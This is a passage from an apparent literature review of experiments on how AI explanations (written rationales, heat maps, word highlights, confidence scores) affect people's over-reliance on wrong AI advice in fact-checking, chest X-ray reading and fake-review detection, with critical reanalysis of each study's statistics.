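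The data give no reason to think that showing a judgment alone is safe. The largest non-significant fall was 0.343, almost the same as the significant fall of 0.356 with judgment and confidence. Jain and colleagues therefore repeat the mistake that Gelman described when they say that people over-rely on the judgment if something else accompanies it.

The claim that the full display did more harm than its parts did separately has better support. Its fall was at least 0.425 larger than the fall with the judgment alone or with reasoning but no judgment. If the groups were about equally large, that is roughly 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. Jain and colleagues don't report this comparison for wrong answers. The larger fall also doesn't show that the parts reinforce each other, because two separate falls of about 0.3 would add up to most of the full display's 0.768.

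Readers can sometimes infer the AI's judgment from its reasoning, even when the judgment is left out. In an example of the display, the reasoning is "Multiple sources confirm that strawberries are a source of Vitamin C", which makes the AI's conclusion clear without a label. The condition with reasoning but no judgment therefore tested the effect of removing the label more than the effect of hiding the verdict.

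The study also had no group that saw the evidence and the judgment without the reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the reasoning made the full display worse than the judgment alone. The evidence is unlikely to be the cause, since it did no measurable harm by itself, but a few genuine quotes could make a wrong judgment look well supported.

Search results and evidence significantly raised accuracy when the AI was right, from 71.3 to 79.3 percent, and did not significantly lower it when the AI was wrong. The rough 95 percent interval for the effect when the AI was wrong runs from 6 points worse to 10 points better. Jain and colleagues call this the only assistance that helped without hurting, but by their significance tests the same is true of the judgment alone and the reasoning without a judgment. With those two, accuracy when the AI was wrong was somewhat lower than without assistance.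 Evidence was the only assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent (p = .023), but this was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The full display helped more when the AI was right, with accuracy of 86 percent. At the rates in the study, it would beat the evidence alone if the AI were right on more than about three quarters of the items. The researchers deliberately chose sentences on which the AI was much less accurate than that. They note that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

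Jain and colleagues varied what the explanations contained but presented all of it as text, with the evidence as a numbered list of quotes beside the task. They did not test highlights in a document. Their results suggest that a highlight might do less harm than a rationale because it leaves out the argument and verdict. However, a highlight that comes with a label, as in the praise study, also gives the verdict.

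Two features of the experiment may have affected how much harm the full display did. When several runs reached the AI's final answer, raters saw the one that a model trained on human preferences scored highest, so wrong reasoning may have been more convincing than usual. Raters also saw warnings in several places on the screen that the AI could be misleading, which may have reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

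### Two arguments at once, practice and pay

Jain and colleagues also tested explanations similar to the two-sided ones in the study by Si and colleagues. Raters saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. This removed the measurable harm from wrong answers, but also the benefit from right ones. The display was twice as long as any other, so raters may have ignored it.

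In a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1 percent, and the full display with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent (p = .004).

Practice may also account for much of the two-point accuracy gain in the study's headline result. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters decided the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 89.3 percent with unassisted raters and 91.3 percent with raters who saw evidence. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round, while many of the raters who saw evidence could have practised in earlier rounds. In the last round, the same method reached 90.3 percent without assistance and 90.5 percent with evidence.

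Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4 to 67.1 percent (p = .049). But among raters offered the bonus, those shown evidence, reasoning and judgment still did far worse on these sentences than those without assistance (−1.108 in log-odds). Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze study, but a rater who works harder on a doubtful sentence may only find more arguments that seem to support the AI.

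### Explanations beside the source documents

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a different combination. They posted the paper in January 2026, and Sun, a co-author, later included it in her thesis. All 208 participants saw the AI's verdict and a certainty percentage, and all could open two source documents with a click. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one of three texts:

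- a verdict explanation, which argued for the AI's answer by quoting or summarising the documents
- an uncertainty explanation, which described what in the documents made the AI more or less certain
- a control text, which only repeated the verdict and the percentage

Participants all judged the same eight claims from fact-checking websites, with up to five minutes for each. The AI, a mid-sized open model called Qwen2.5, was right about four of them. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer or do more research. They also marked the information they had based their decision on, and rated how confident they were and how useful the explanation was.

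| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | Control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's answer when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's answer when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Based the decision on the documents | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Based the decision on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

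Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the three groups used the AI's answer (p = .164), and no sign that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right. They conclude that explanations focused on evidence do not necessarily lead to over-reliance when people can read that evidence.

But the study can't rule out a moderate increase in over-reliance, which was 4 points higher with verdict explanations than with the control text. Each person saw only four wrong answers. For that reason alone, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 4 points lower to 12 points higher, and differences between people would widen it. In the praise study, rationales raised over-reliance by about 6 points, well inside this range. The result is also compatible with the DeepMind study, where the large fall was relative to people who saw no AI output. In the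 experiment by Warren and colleagues, any harm from the verdict itself would affect all three groups equally, so it would not appear in the comparison.

The option to do more research probably lowered over-reliance too, because unsure participants could decline the AI's answer without calling it wrong. People in the study by Si and colleagues had to choose true or false, so their 65 percent over-reliance is not comparable with the 32 to 40 percent here.

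Warren and colleagues describe the documents as the information that participants found most useful. They measured this by how often participants said they had based a decision on each type of information, not by asking them to rate the documents' usefulness directly. Participants cited the documents most often, for 67.8 percent of decisions overall. In the uncertainty group, explanations were close behind, and the difference was not significant (p = .241).

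All but 3 of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas people in the earlier experiment that Sun cites usually left the linked sources unopened. This is probably because the documents in this study were short and already on the page. Pilot participants had focused so much on the documents that the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI.

But people who got a real explanation were much less likely to open both documents every time. They may have used the explanation to find what they needed, or trusted it to summarise the rest. With two short documents, this did not measurably increase the number of errors they accepted. It could do so with long documents, where the sentence that contradicts the AI may be in a part they don't open.

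Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that access to them reduced over-reliance. Warren and colleagues plausibly suggest that it did, partly because participants described finding errors by comparing the explanation with the source. In a small experiment by Si and colleagues that did include a group without documents, adding the passages to an explanation brought no significant improvement.

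People who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more (r = .26) and the documents less (r = −.29). The paper also gives a correlation between trust and following the AI that is positive over all participants (.425) but negative within each of the three groups. The groups had nearly the same average trust, so at least one of these signs must be wrong.

### Uncertainty in words

Most systems that report uncertainty use a number, such as "31% certainty". A written explanation is meant to give the reason for the doubt, for example that two sources disagree. This could help people more than a number if it directs them to the disputed point.

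Warren and colleagues began with the probabilities that the model gave to three possible verdicts: true, false and not enough information. They measured its uncertainty by their entropy:

uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p over the three verdicts)

If the model gives one verdict a probability of 90 percent and the other two 5 percent each, the entropy is 0.39 with natural logarithms. If it assigns each verdict a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10, the maximum. The method then looks for pairs of passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict, and instructs the model to explain how each pair affected its certainty.

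One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it. The AI correctly judged this false, with 31 percent certainty. Its uncertainty explanation first cited a source's denial that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" that energy, and counted this as a reason for more certainty. It then took the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same sentence, without the denial, and counted them as agreeing with the claim, which reduced its certainty. The source itself contained no such disagreement. The explanation may or may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it gives the reader a poor reason to doubt that answer.

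Participants had mixed opinions of these explanations, and one called some of them "very contradictory". People who saw them used wrong answers 7 points less often than people who saw verdict explanations, but they also used right answers about 5 points less often. Both differences could be due to chance. If both are real, the explanations mostly made people more cautious in general.

The numbers themselves influenced people, who used the AI's answer 63 percent of the time when its certainty was above 50 percent and 47 percent of the time when it was below. This could not improve their decisions, because the researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. That choice separates the effect of certainty from the effect of correctness, but it also removes the main reason to report certainty. In the DeepMind study, where higher confidence meant higher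 accuracy, adding confidence scores to the full display made little difference to how often people caught the AI's errors. The sentences people rated all had low scores, so raters could see that the AI was unsure but could hardly tell from the scores which of its answers were wrong.

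## Reading chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

Participants in the fact-checking studies could check an explanation against documents that anyone can read, but checking one against a chest X-ray takes training. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once*, gave 85 doctors and medical students AI advice on X-rays with a written explanation, a heat map over the image, both or neither. When the advice was wrong, participants accepted it more often with the text alone than with the map alone or with both.

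The study can show how professionals respond to evidence described in text compared with evidence marked on an image, and whether adding a heat map makes a text explanation safer. It can't show how well highlighted words work, because they differ from heat maps. Highlighted words have clear edges and mean something on their own, while a heat map is a blurred patch of colour, and the reader has to know what a healthy lung looks like to say what is wrong there.

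### The experiment

The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They ranged from medical students to radiology trainees, mostly in the UK and Romania, and had to pass a short screening with three X-rays. Each judged 80 images, 20 in each condition, with the conditions in random order. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right on 70 percent of the images.

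Every image appeared equally often in each of the four conditions, so no display had easier images than another. The same image classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI so that their experience with one display would not affect how they treated the next.

A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the text explanations. It wrote each one to fit the finding it had already chosen, and could mention the finding's location, size or severity. The heat maps, or saliency maps, came from Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's score for a finding. They were coarse because the model divided each image into a grid of only 7 by 7 squares.

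All four conditions included AI advice, so the study can't show how many of the wrong findings participants would have reported on their own.

### Two kinds of correctness

An AI can give the right advice for the wrong reasons. It might correctly suggest pneumonia but describe a shadow in a part of the lung where there is none. It can also give wrong advice with a mostly true explanation, such as when it describes a real cloudy patch that has some other cause.

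To separate the two, three radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was present. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. An explanation can score well on this scale and still be unfaithful. Kayser and colleagues then split the ratings at the middle, which gave four cells:

| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
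| **Advice right** | Confusing | Convincing |
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |

An explanation should help in the convincing cell, where it supports good advice, and in the revealing cell, where its flaws show that the advice is bad. It should do harm in the other two cells.

The researchers assigned the displays at random, but the explanations' ratings depended on the images. If an image contains something that looks like pneumonia, a wrong suggestion of pneumonia probably gets a highly rated explanation, but the image is also hard to judge without one. The fairest comparison within a cell is therefore with participants who saw similar images and no explanation.

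### What the participants got right

The differences below are in percentage points and come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between images.

| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| All images | No significant difference between the four conditions |
| All wrong advice | Text alone 7.3 points less accurate than both together and 6.2 less than the map alone (p < .05 for each) |
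| Misleading | Agreement with the wrong advice 10.1 points higher with text alone than with no explanation (p < .05) |
| Confusing | Text alone 6.6 points more accurate than the map and 5.7 more than both together (p < .05 for each) |
| Misleading and confusing | Map 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation (p < .05), both together 3.9 less (p = .06) |
| Convincing and revealing | Both together 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation (p < .005), 7.1 more than text alone (p < .005) and 4.5 more than the map alone (p < .05) |

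Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 percent with the other explanations. If text raised agreement with wrong advice by about 7 points, these averages imply that it raised agreement with right advice by only about 2. Because the AI was right 70 percent of the time, the gain from following more right advice nearly offset the loss from following more wrong advice, so overall accuracy hardly differed.

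Kayser and colleagues conclude that text alone leads to over-reliance. But for wrong advice as a whole, the significant differences they list are between text alone and the two displays that included a map, not between text alone and no explanation. The evidence that text is worse than no explanation comes from the misleading cell. That cell is probably small, perhaps fewer than a dozen images, because only about 24 of the 80 images had wrong advice and most of their explanations got low ratings. Some of the study's results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, but the benefit of showing both text and a map in the convincing and revealing cells remained.

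The study's definition of an error is also open to some doubt. The researchers dropped images that one radiologist had marked "not present" and another "definitely present", but kept those with a mix of "not present" and "maybe present" and used the majority answer. A participant who answered "maybe present" could therefore be marked wrong despite agreeing with one of the three radiologists.

### Why the map may have helped

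The results of this 2 x 2 design hint at an interaction between text and map that the praise study did not find. In the convincing and revealing cells together, participants were right 76.5 percent of the time with text alone. The reported differences imply accuracy of about 77.3 percent with no explanation, 79.1 with the map and 83.6 with both. If the effects of text and map added up, accuracy with both would have been about 78 percent. By a rough calculation, the extra 5 points are borderline significant, so the interaction is plausible but not established.

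Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants may have over-relied on the text explanations because fluent sentences sound confident and human. Assertive wording can't be the whole explanation, because participants who saw both text and heat maps read the same kind of text but accepted fewer wrong findings than those who saw text alone.

Participants may also have trusted the AI with text more. They guessed it was 17 percent more accurate than the AI with maps, although the two were equally accurate. But they liked the combined display nearly as much as text alone (average ranks of 2.05 and 1.85 out of 4), so a general preference doesn't easily explain the gap between those two displays. They also gave these opinions at the end, when agreeing with an AI may already have made it seem more accurate.

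Extra time is also an unlikely reason. Participants took 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation, 39.6 with the map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so adding the map to the text took only 0.3 seconds more.

The data can't separate two explanations for why adding a map to the text reduced over-reliance. The map may have let participants check the text, for example by showing that the model had used a different part of the lung from the one the text described. Or a strange-looking map may have made them doubt the AI. The first explanation fits the results somewhat better, since the combined display helped most when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. But when participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated worse maps as more useful, which suggests that they treated a bad map as a warning. A follow-up study could pair the text with a map from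 a different image. If that reduced over-reliance just as much, it would mean the map works by creating doubt.

The study also can't separate the effects of format from those of content, a problem it shares with the fact-checking studies. The text named a kind of abnormality and often described its severity, while the heat map showed only a location. A short note such as "lower left lung" would have matched the map's content more closely.

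### Doctors' preferences and expertise

Participants ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also rated text the most useful case by case. They caught the fewest errors with text alone, but a hospital that asked its doctors which display to use would probably choose it.

These results may not apply to specialist radiologists, who can check a description against the image more easily. DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a dermatology study in which AI-written explanations often made participants more confident in wrong answers, even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations poor. Trained clinicians were harder to persuade, probably because they could see that the explanation didn't fit the picture. The tutors in the praise study were also trained, but showed no sign of being better at the task.

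### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Researchers have paid more attention to wrong advice than to right advice with a bad explanation. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) lists only three earlier studies of this confusing combination, including one by Kayser and colleagues. Spitzer's team tested it with 160 people, who had to tell apart three styles of architecture in photographs.

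The researchers divided participants into four equal groups. One had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct written explanation, and one saw the answer with an incorrect written explanation. The AI's answer was always right. The incorrect explanations described features that were visible in the building but attributed them to the wrong style. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group had, then six more alone.

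Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they had the AI's help and afterwards, when they worked alone. They also showed a poorer understanding of the styles when asked to describe them. A measure of reliance would miss this lasting harm, because someone can accept a right answer and still learn a false rule from the explanation.

In the X-ray study, by contrast, text did better than the other explanations when the AI's answer was correct but its explanation was not. This may be because the two studies meant different things by an "incorrect" explanation. The X-ray model generated its text to fit the finding, so even a poor explanation supported the right answer, and participants who believed it were right by luck. Spitzer and colleagues' incorrect explanations didn't fit the answers they came with, so readers who took them seriously had a reason to reject those answers.

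Morrison and colleagues had earlier asked people to identify birds with AI support and given some of them deliberately misleading explanations. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026). In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) call the danger in the misleading cell the "white box paradox", meaning that a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice.

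### Human and machine highlights

Kayser and colleagues tested one method of making heat maps. If it helps participants little, the cause may be the method or the heat map format itself. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) examined this question for text by comparing explanations from people with explanations from machines.

They first had 40 people answer questions about short passages and justify their answers, either by highlighting the passage or by writing an explanation. This produced 74 highlighted passages and 82 written explanations. Of the written explanations, 60 only copied or paraphrased the source, often with a remark about where to find the sentence. Only 6 clarified something or said why another answer was wrong. For questions like these, written explanations mostly pointed to evidence in the passage, as highlights do.

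The machine highlights came from integrated gradients and conservative LRP, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. The researchers applied both to BERT, a language model from 2018. The machine highlights overlapped with the human highlights by only about a fifth and were scattered across the passage. To make them look more like the human ones, the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words.

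A new group of 136 people then judged whether answers were right, with at least 15 people in each of nine conditions. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and every explanation supported the answer it came with. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. They tested highlights and written explanations on different questions, so the two halves of this table can't be compared.

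| What people saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| **Highlight questions** | |
| No highlights | 79.2% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| **Text questions** | |
| No explanation | 72.5% |
| Sentences from the source | 67.5% |
| Human explanations | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT explanations | 67.5% |

None of the differences in accuracy within either half was significant, but with so few people per condition, that is weak evidence that the conditions were equally accurate. The 9-point gap between integrated gradients and human highlights has a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 20 points, and allowing for differences between people would widen it. Pafla and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the average benefit of explanations was 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that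 small would take roughly 3,200 people per condition.

The ratings differed more clearly. People rated human highlights as more helpful than those from either machine method, and the gap with integrated gradients was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. They were also faster with human highlights than with integrated gradients. But they rated human highlights as no more helpful than a mark on the AI's answer alone, so showing where the answer came from may have been enough.

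### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

In one task, the question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights marked the nearby words "posthumously declared", which match the question. A reader who sees this match has an apparent reason to accept the answer and less reason to check the start of the same sentence, where the correct title appears. With scattered highlights, the reader lacks this reassurance and may go back to the passage.

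Across all conditions, people accepted 95 percent of the right answers and 48 percent of the wrong ones. Because they already accepted nearly all the right answers, a clearer explanation could change the results mainly by changing how many wrong ones they accepted.

This also helps explain why people who trusted the AI more did worse (r = −.38). The AI was wrong on half the questions, and almost all the variation in scores came from those questions, so suspicion helped. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the same suspicion might cause more mistakes than it prevents. The correlation also doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes. Participants rated their trust after the last question, and those who had spotted several errors had good reason to give a low rating.

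Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge highlights by whether the marked words are the ones they would have chosen. The researchers noticed this in themselves when reviewing the machine highlights before the study. If they are right, people rate highlights more favorably for being plausible, even though human highlights can't be faithful to a model that played no part in making them.

The human highlights show that the poor ratings for integrated gradients were mostly a problem with that method, not with highlights in general. Testing only integrated gradients would have made highlights seem slow and unhelpful. Grad-CAM's coarse patches may likewise explain the low ranking of the heat maps in the X-ray study. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) also found signs that Grad-CAM maps may help people less than expected, and that showing similar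 examples improved decisions the most. A sharper map might get better ratings from doctors, but it could also make wrong advice more convincing.

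## What readers understand from highlighted words: the fake-review study

Doctors in the X-ray study liked text explanations best, although they caught the fewest errors with them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found a similar preference when 166 people compared written explanations with highlighted words for online reviews that might be fake. Participants rated the written explanations higher on every scale, including ease of understanding. But the study didn't test what they had understood, and other experiments suggest that feeling you understand something is poor evidence that you do.

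### Explanations built from shoppers' own reasoning

The researchers first studied people's mental models, meaning their own ideas about what makes a review look fake. They interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, and had them think aloud while judging genuine and fake reviews. Participants tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, studio-quality photos and repeated urging to buy.

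Naveed and colleagues wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0. They told the model to decide whether a review was real or fake and then give at least two or three reasons, each with a cue from the review, how a person would perceive it, and why it mattered. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language for shoppers.

One review describes a toy as a daughter's Christmas present and later as a son's birthday present. The written explanation listed this contradiction first, then the review's generic praise, awkward grammar and empty superlatives about the brand.

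The highlights came from a different system, a classifier some of the same researchers had built earlier. The researchers coloured the words green or red using LRP, a word-scoring method that Pafla and colleagues also tested.

### What participants preferred

The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw three real and three fake reviews, with both explanations shown, and had to spend at least two minutes on each review. Participants then answered 13 questions about which explanation was better, and the researchers coded the answers from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better).

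| Scale | What participants compared | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Which explanation satisfied them more | 1.33 |
| Understandability | Which was easier to understand, clearer and more transparent | 1.31 |
| Trust | Which increased their trust in the decision | 1.22 |
| Decision support | Which helped them decide | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | Which convinced them more | 1.04 |
| Mental effort | Which took less effort | 0.83 |

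All six averages are far from zero. The significance tests treat the 996 sets of ratings as independent, even though each participant gave six sets. This hardly affects the result, because even if each participant's six sets had been identical, the smallest average would be more than eight standard errors above zero.

In written comments, most participants criticized the highlighting, often as confusing or arbitrary. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". A few liked highlighting because it was quick to read. Some found the written explanations too long, and several suggested combining the two.

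### Felt understanding

The understandability scale measures how well readers feel they understand, and in this study it hardly differs from general approval. Its estimated correlation was .99 with satisfaction and .97 with trust. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and suggest a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating.

Mental effort was the exception, correlating only .21 to .35 with the other scales. This may be partly because its questions asked which explanation was more demanding, so readers would be expected to choose the one they liked less. Anyone who kept choosing the one they preferred would have lowered both the average and the correlations.

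One understandability question asked which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The researchers had written the prompt to match people's reasoning rather than reproduce the classifier's logic, and they had ChatGPT give its verdict before its reasons. Participants may have felt they could see how the AI worked because the explanation resembled their own thinking.

At least one of the reasons they read was wrong. The fifth review was supposedly about an e-book, but it was a garbled story that kept repeating that some men were in a bar. ChatGPT correctly labeled it fake and cited the repetition, but it also cited the lack of detail about the Kindle's screen or battery life, which an e-book review has no reason to mention. A reader who accepted this explanation could learn a false rule about fake reviews and still rate the explanation as clear.

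The study also can't show why people preferred the text. The two explanations came from different systems, and ChatGPT could connect distant sentences, whereas the highlights only marked individual words. The highlighted reviews had also lost their capitals and punctuation, which made them harder to read. No condition used a ChatGPT explanation written without the interview findings, so the benefit of designing around mental models is unknown.

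Naveed and colleagues describe their comparison as specific to fake reviews, where genuine and fake texts use similar vocabulary. Single words may be more informative in tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured only people's perceptions. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether its convincing style would lead people to accept a wrong classification.

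### Two reasons from the same words

The request for a short note identifies a real gap in word highlighting. Suppose an AI marks this review as fake and highlights two words:

"I bought this for my **daughter**, and my **son** was so happy to unwrap his present."

One reader concludes that the AI detected a contradiction, since the present was for the daughter but the son unwrapped it. Another concludes that the AI counts any mention of children as a sign of a fake review, perhaps because fake reviewers often invent families. Both reasons fit the highlighted words and the verdict, but they lead to different expectations. If the next review is "My daughter loves it", only the second reader has a reason to expect a verdict of fake.

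Readers also have to guess what the marks are for. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people mark text for many purposes, such as summarising it, remembering it or flagging a contradiction. An AI's highlights might likewise contain everything needed for the decision or only some of the evidence that influenced it.

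A note saying "the present changes from the daughter's to the son's" would make clear which reason the system is giving, but not whether that reason was the real one. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a more general version of this idea, in which designers pair two explanations so that the second clears up likely misunderstandings of the first without repeating it.

### Four ways to test understanding

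Researchers can ask questions with a right answer to find out which reason a reader has inferred. The sample items below use the review about the daughter and son.

| Test | Sample item | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output on a new case | The next review is "My daughter loves it." Will the AI mark it as real or fake? | People may simply judge the review themselves |
| Predict the output after an edit | The ending becomes "and she was so happy to unwrap her present." Will the AI still mark the review as fake? | A right answer about one edit may not carry over to other cases |
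| What the explanation states | True or false: the AI highlighted "son" as important. | People can read the highlights correctly and infer the wrong reason |
| What the explanation leaves unspecified | True, false or cannot tell: the AI marked the review as fake because of a contradiction. | People may choose "cannot tell" because they are confused |

In the first two tests, the researcher gets the right answer by running the AI on the new or edited text. Predicting a new case is closest to what someone needs to do when they use the system again. But if the AI is usually right, a person who is good at spotting fake reviews can predict its verdicts without learning anything from the explanation. Accurate predictions are therefore evidence that the explanation helped only if people who saw no explanation predict less accurately.

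An edit distinguishes the two readers in the example better, because the first expects the verdict to change once the contradiction is gone and the second expects it to stay the same. But each has an even chance of guessing correctly, and a person may know that changing "son" matters without knowing why. The edited text can also differ from the original in unintended ways. In the example, the edit removes one of the two children as well as the contradiction, so a change of verdict would not prove that the AI had detected the contradiction.

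Questions about what the explanation states are the easiest to write and mark. They mainly test whether people have read it properly, and readers can get perfect scores even when the explanation is unfaithful. When a question is about something the explanation doesn't specify, the right answer is "cannot tell", even if the reader guesses correctly about the AI.

### Reading too much into a clear explanation

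In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK the last two kinds of question. They connect the problem to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to feel that they understand something much more deeply than they do. They cite earlier work in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single decisions. Someone who did this with the example review might conclude that "son" always makes the AI more likely to judge a review fake.

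The participants saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from health measures such as blood glucose and body mass index. The explanations took four forms: the model itself, a chart of how its prediction changed with two of the measures, a statement of what would have changed the prediction, and a bar chart of how important each measure was. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were faithful.

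For each explanation, participants judged one statement about what it contained and one about something it left out. The bar chart, the closest of the four to highlighted words, showed how much each measure mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. One statement was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer from the explanation", although the statement sounds plausible.

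With all four explanations, people did better on stated information than on unspecified information. They understood the two charts best, but were more likely to read too much into them. Those who misread an explanation in this way were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to misinterpret, but the design of the questions allows another interpretation. The correct answer was always "true" or "false" for stated information and always "cannot infer" for unspecified information. A confused participant who kept choosing "cannot infer" would get every question about stated information wrong and every question about unspecified information right. A confusing explanation would therefore seem less misleading even if nobody had understood its limits. This would also explain why people who answered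 correctly about unspecified information were less confident. A separate "I don't know" option would have helped distinguish confusion from understanding.

The participants who confidently answered "true" or "false" to these questions still claimed knowledge that the explanation could not have given them. It is unclear whether clear explanations cause more of this or confusing ones only hide it.

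### Graphs and written lists

Another experiment compared graphical and written versions of the same explanations, and measured both how well participants felt they understood and how well they did when tested. The 280 participants estimated either people's risk of obesity or defendants' risk of reoffending, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their estimate. The researchers did not randomise participants' knowledge or the difficulty of the two topics, so the results for each topic are best read separately.

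The explanations used three techniques. One listed how much each fact about a person had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Another gave a rule, for example that a family history of obesity, a certain age and no exercise together made the prediction 90 percent certain. The third described a change that would have led to a different prediction. Each technique had a graphical version and a written version, and a control group saw only the AI's answer. With two topics, this made 14 groups of 20 people.

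Participants tried to pick out the facts that the AI had used. The researchers compared their choices with the facts in the explanation:

precision = chosen facts that appear in the explanation ÷ all chosen facts

recall = chosen facts that appear in the explanation ÷ all facts in the explanation

The technique clearly affected precision on both topics. For obesity, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with the list of contributions, but only about 0.3 with the described change, roughly the same as with no explanation. Precision did not differ significantly between graphs and text. On the obesity task, recall was better with text for rules and the list of contributions, and better with graphs for the described change.

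People's sense that they understood the AI did not correlate with how well they identified the facts in its explanation, as measured by precision and recall.

These scores test readers on what the explanation stated, so they can penalise a reader who understands its limits. Suppose an explanation describes how more exercise would have changed the prediction. The AI may also have used the person's age, but a participant who chose age would lose precision because the explanation didn't mention it. The low score for this technique may partly reflect how few factors it listed.

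The evidence that graphs increase trust is weak. Graphs raised people's confidence in their revised estimates on the obesity task but not on the reoffending task, and trust questionnaire scores showed no difference on either task. The confidence result was the only significant overall difference between graphs and text in 18 tests, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Long words and strong words

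Highlights should at least make clear how important each word was to the AI. Schuff and colleagues tested whether people read even this correctly. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with darker red for words that had supposedly mattered more to an AI. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers assigned the colours at random, so long or emotional words were no more likely to be dark than other words. Any tendency to rate them higher had to come from the reader.

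Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But their ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. In the example review, "daughter" might therefore seem more important than "son" in the same shade, although the contradiction depends equally on both.

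Participants also gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. They seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves. One participant saw a full stop marked in red but rated it only 3, unsure why it would matter. An AI can rely on punctuation, but a highlight showing this is useful only if the reader believes it.

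The same word also got lower ratings in longer sentences and when other words in the sentence were darker, and ratings rose over the course of the experiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a follow-up using 150 Wikipedia sentences, found that the words next to a highlighted word also influence how important it seems.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers doing a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new participants and importance scores calculated from a real model. Apart from colour, word length was the only factor with a significant effect in all three studies. Emotional words had an effect only in the first study, but the researchers did not test them in the German one. Capital letters and a word's grammatical role mattered only in German.

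When the researchers replaced the coloured words with bar charts, word length no longer distorted the ratings. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors reduced the drift in ratings over time. Neither change would help someone decide between the two readings of "daughter" and "son", because readers would see more accurately how much each word mattered but still not why.

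## Colour-coded reliability and linked evidence: trust, effort and behaviour

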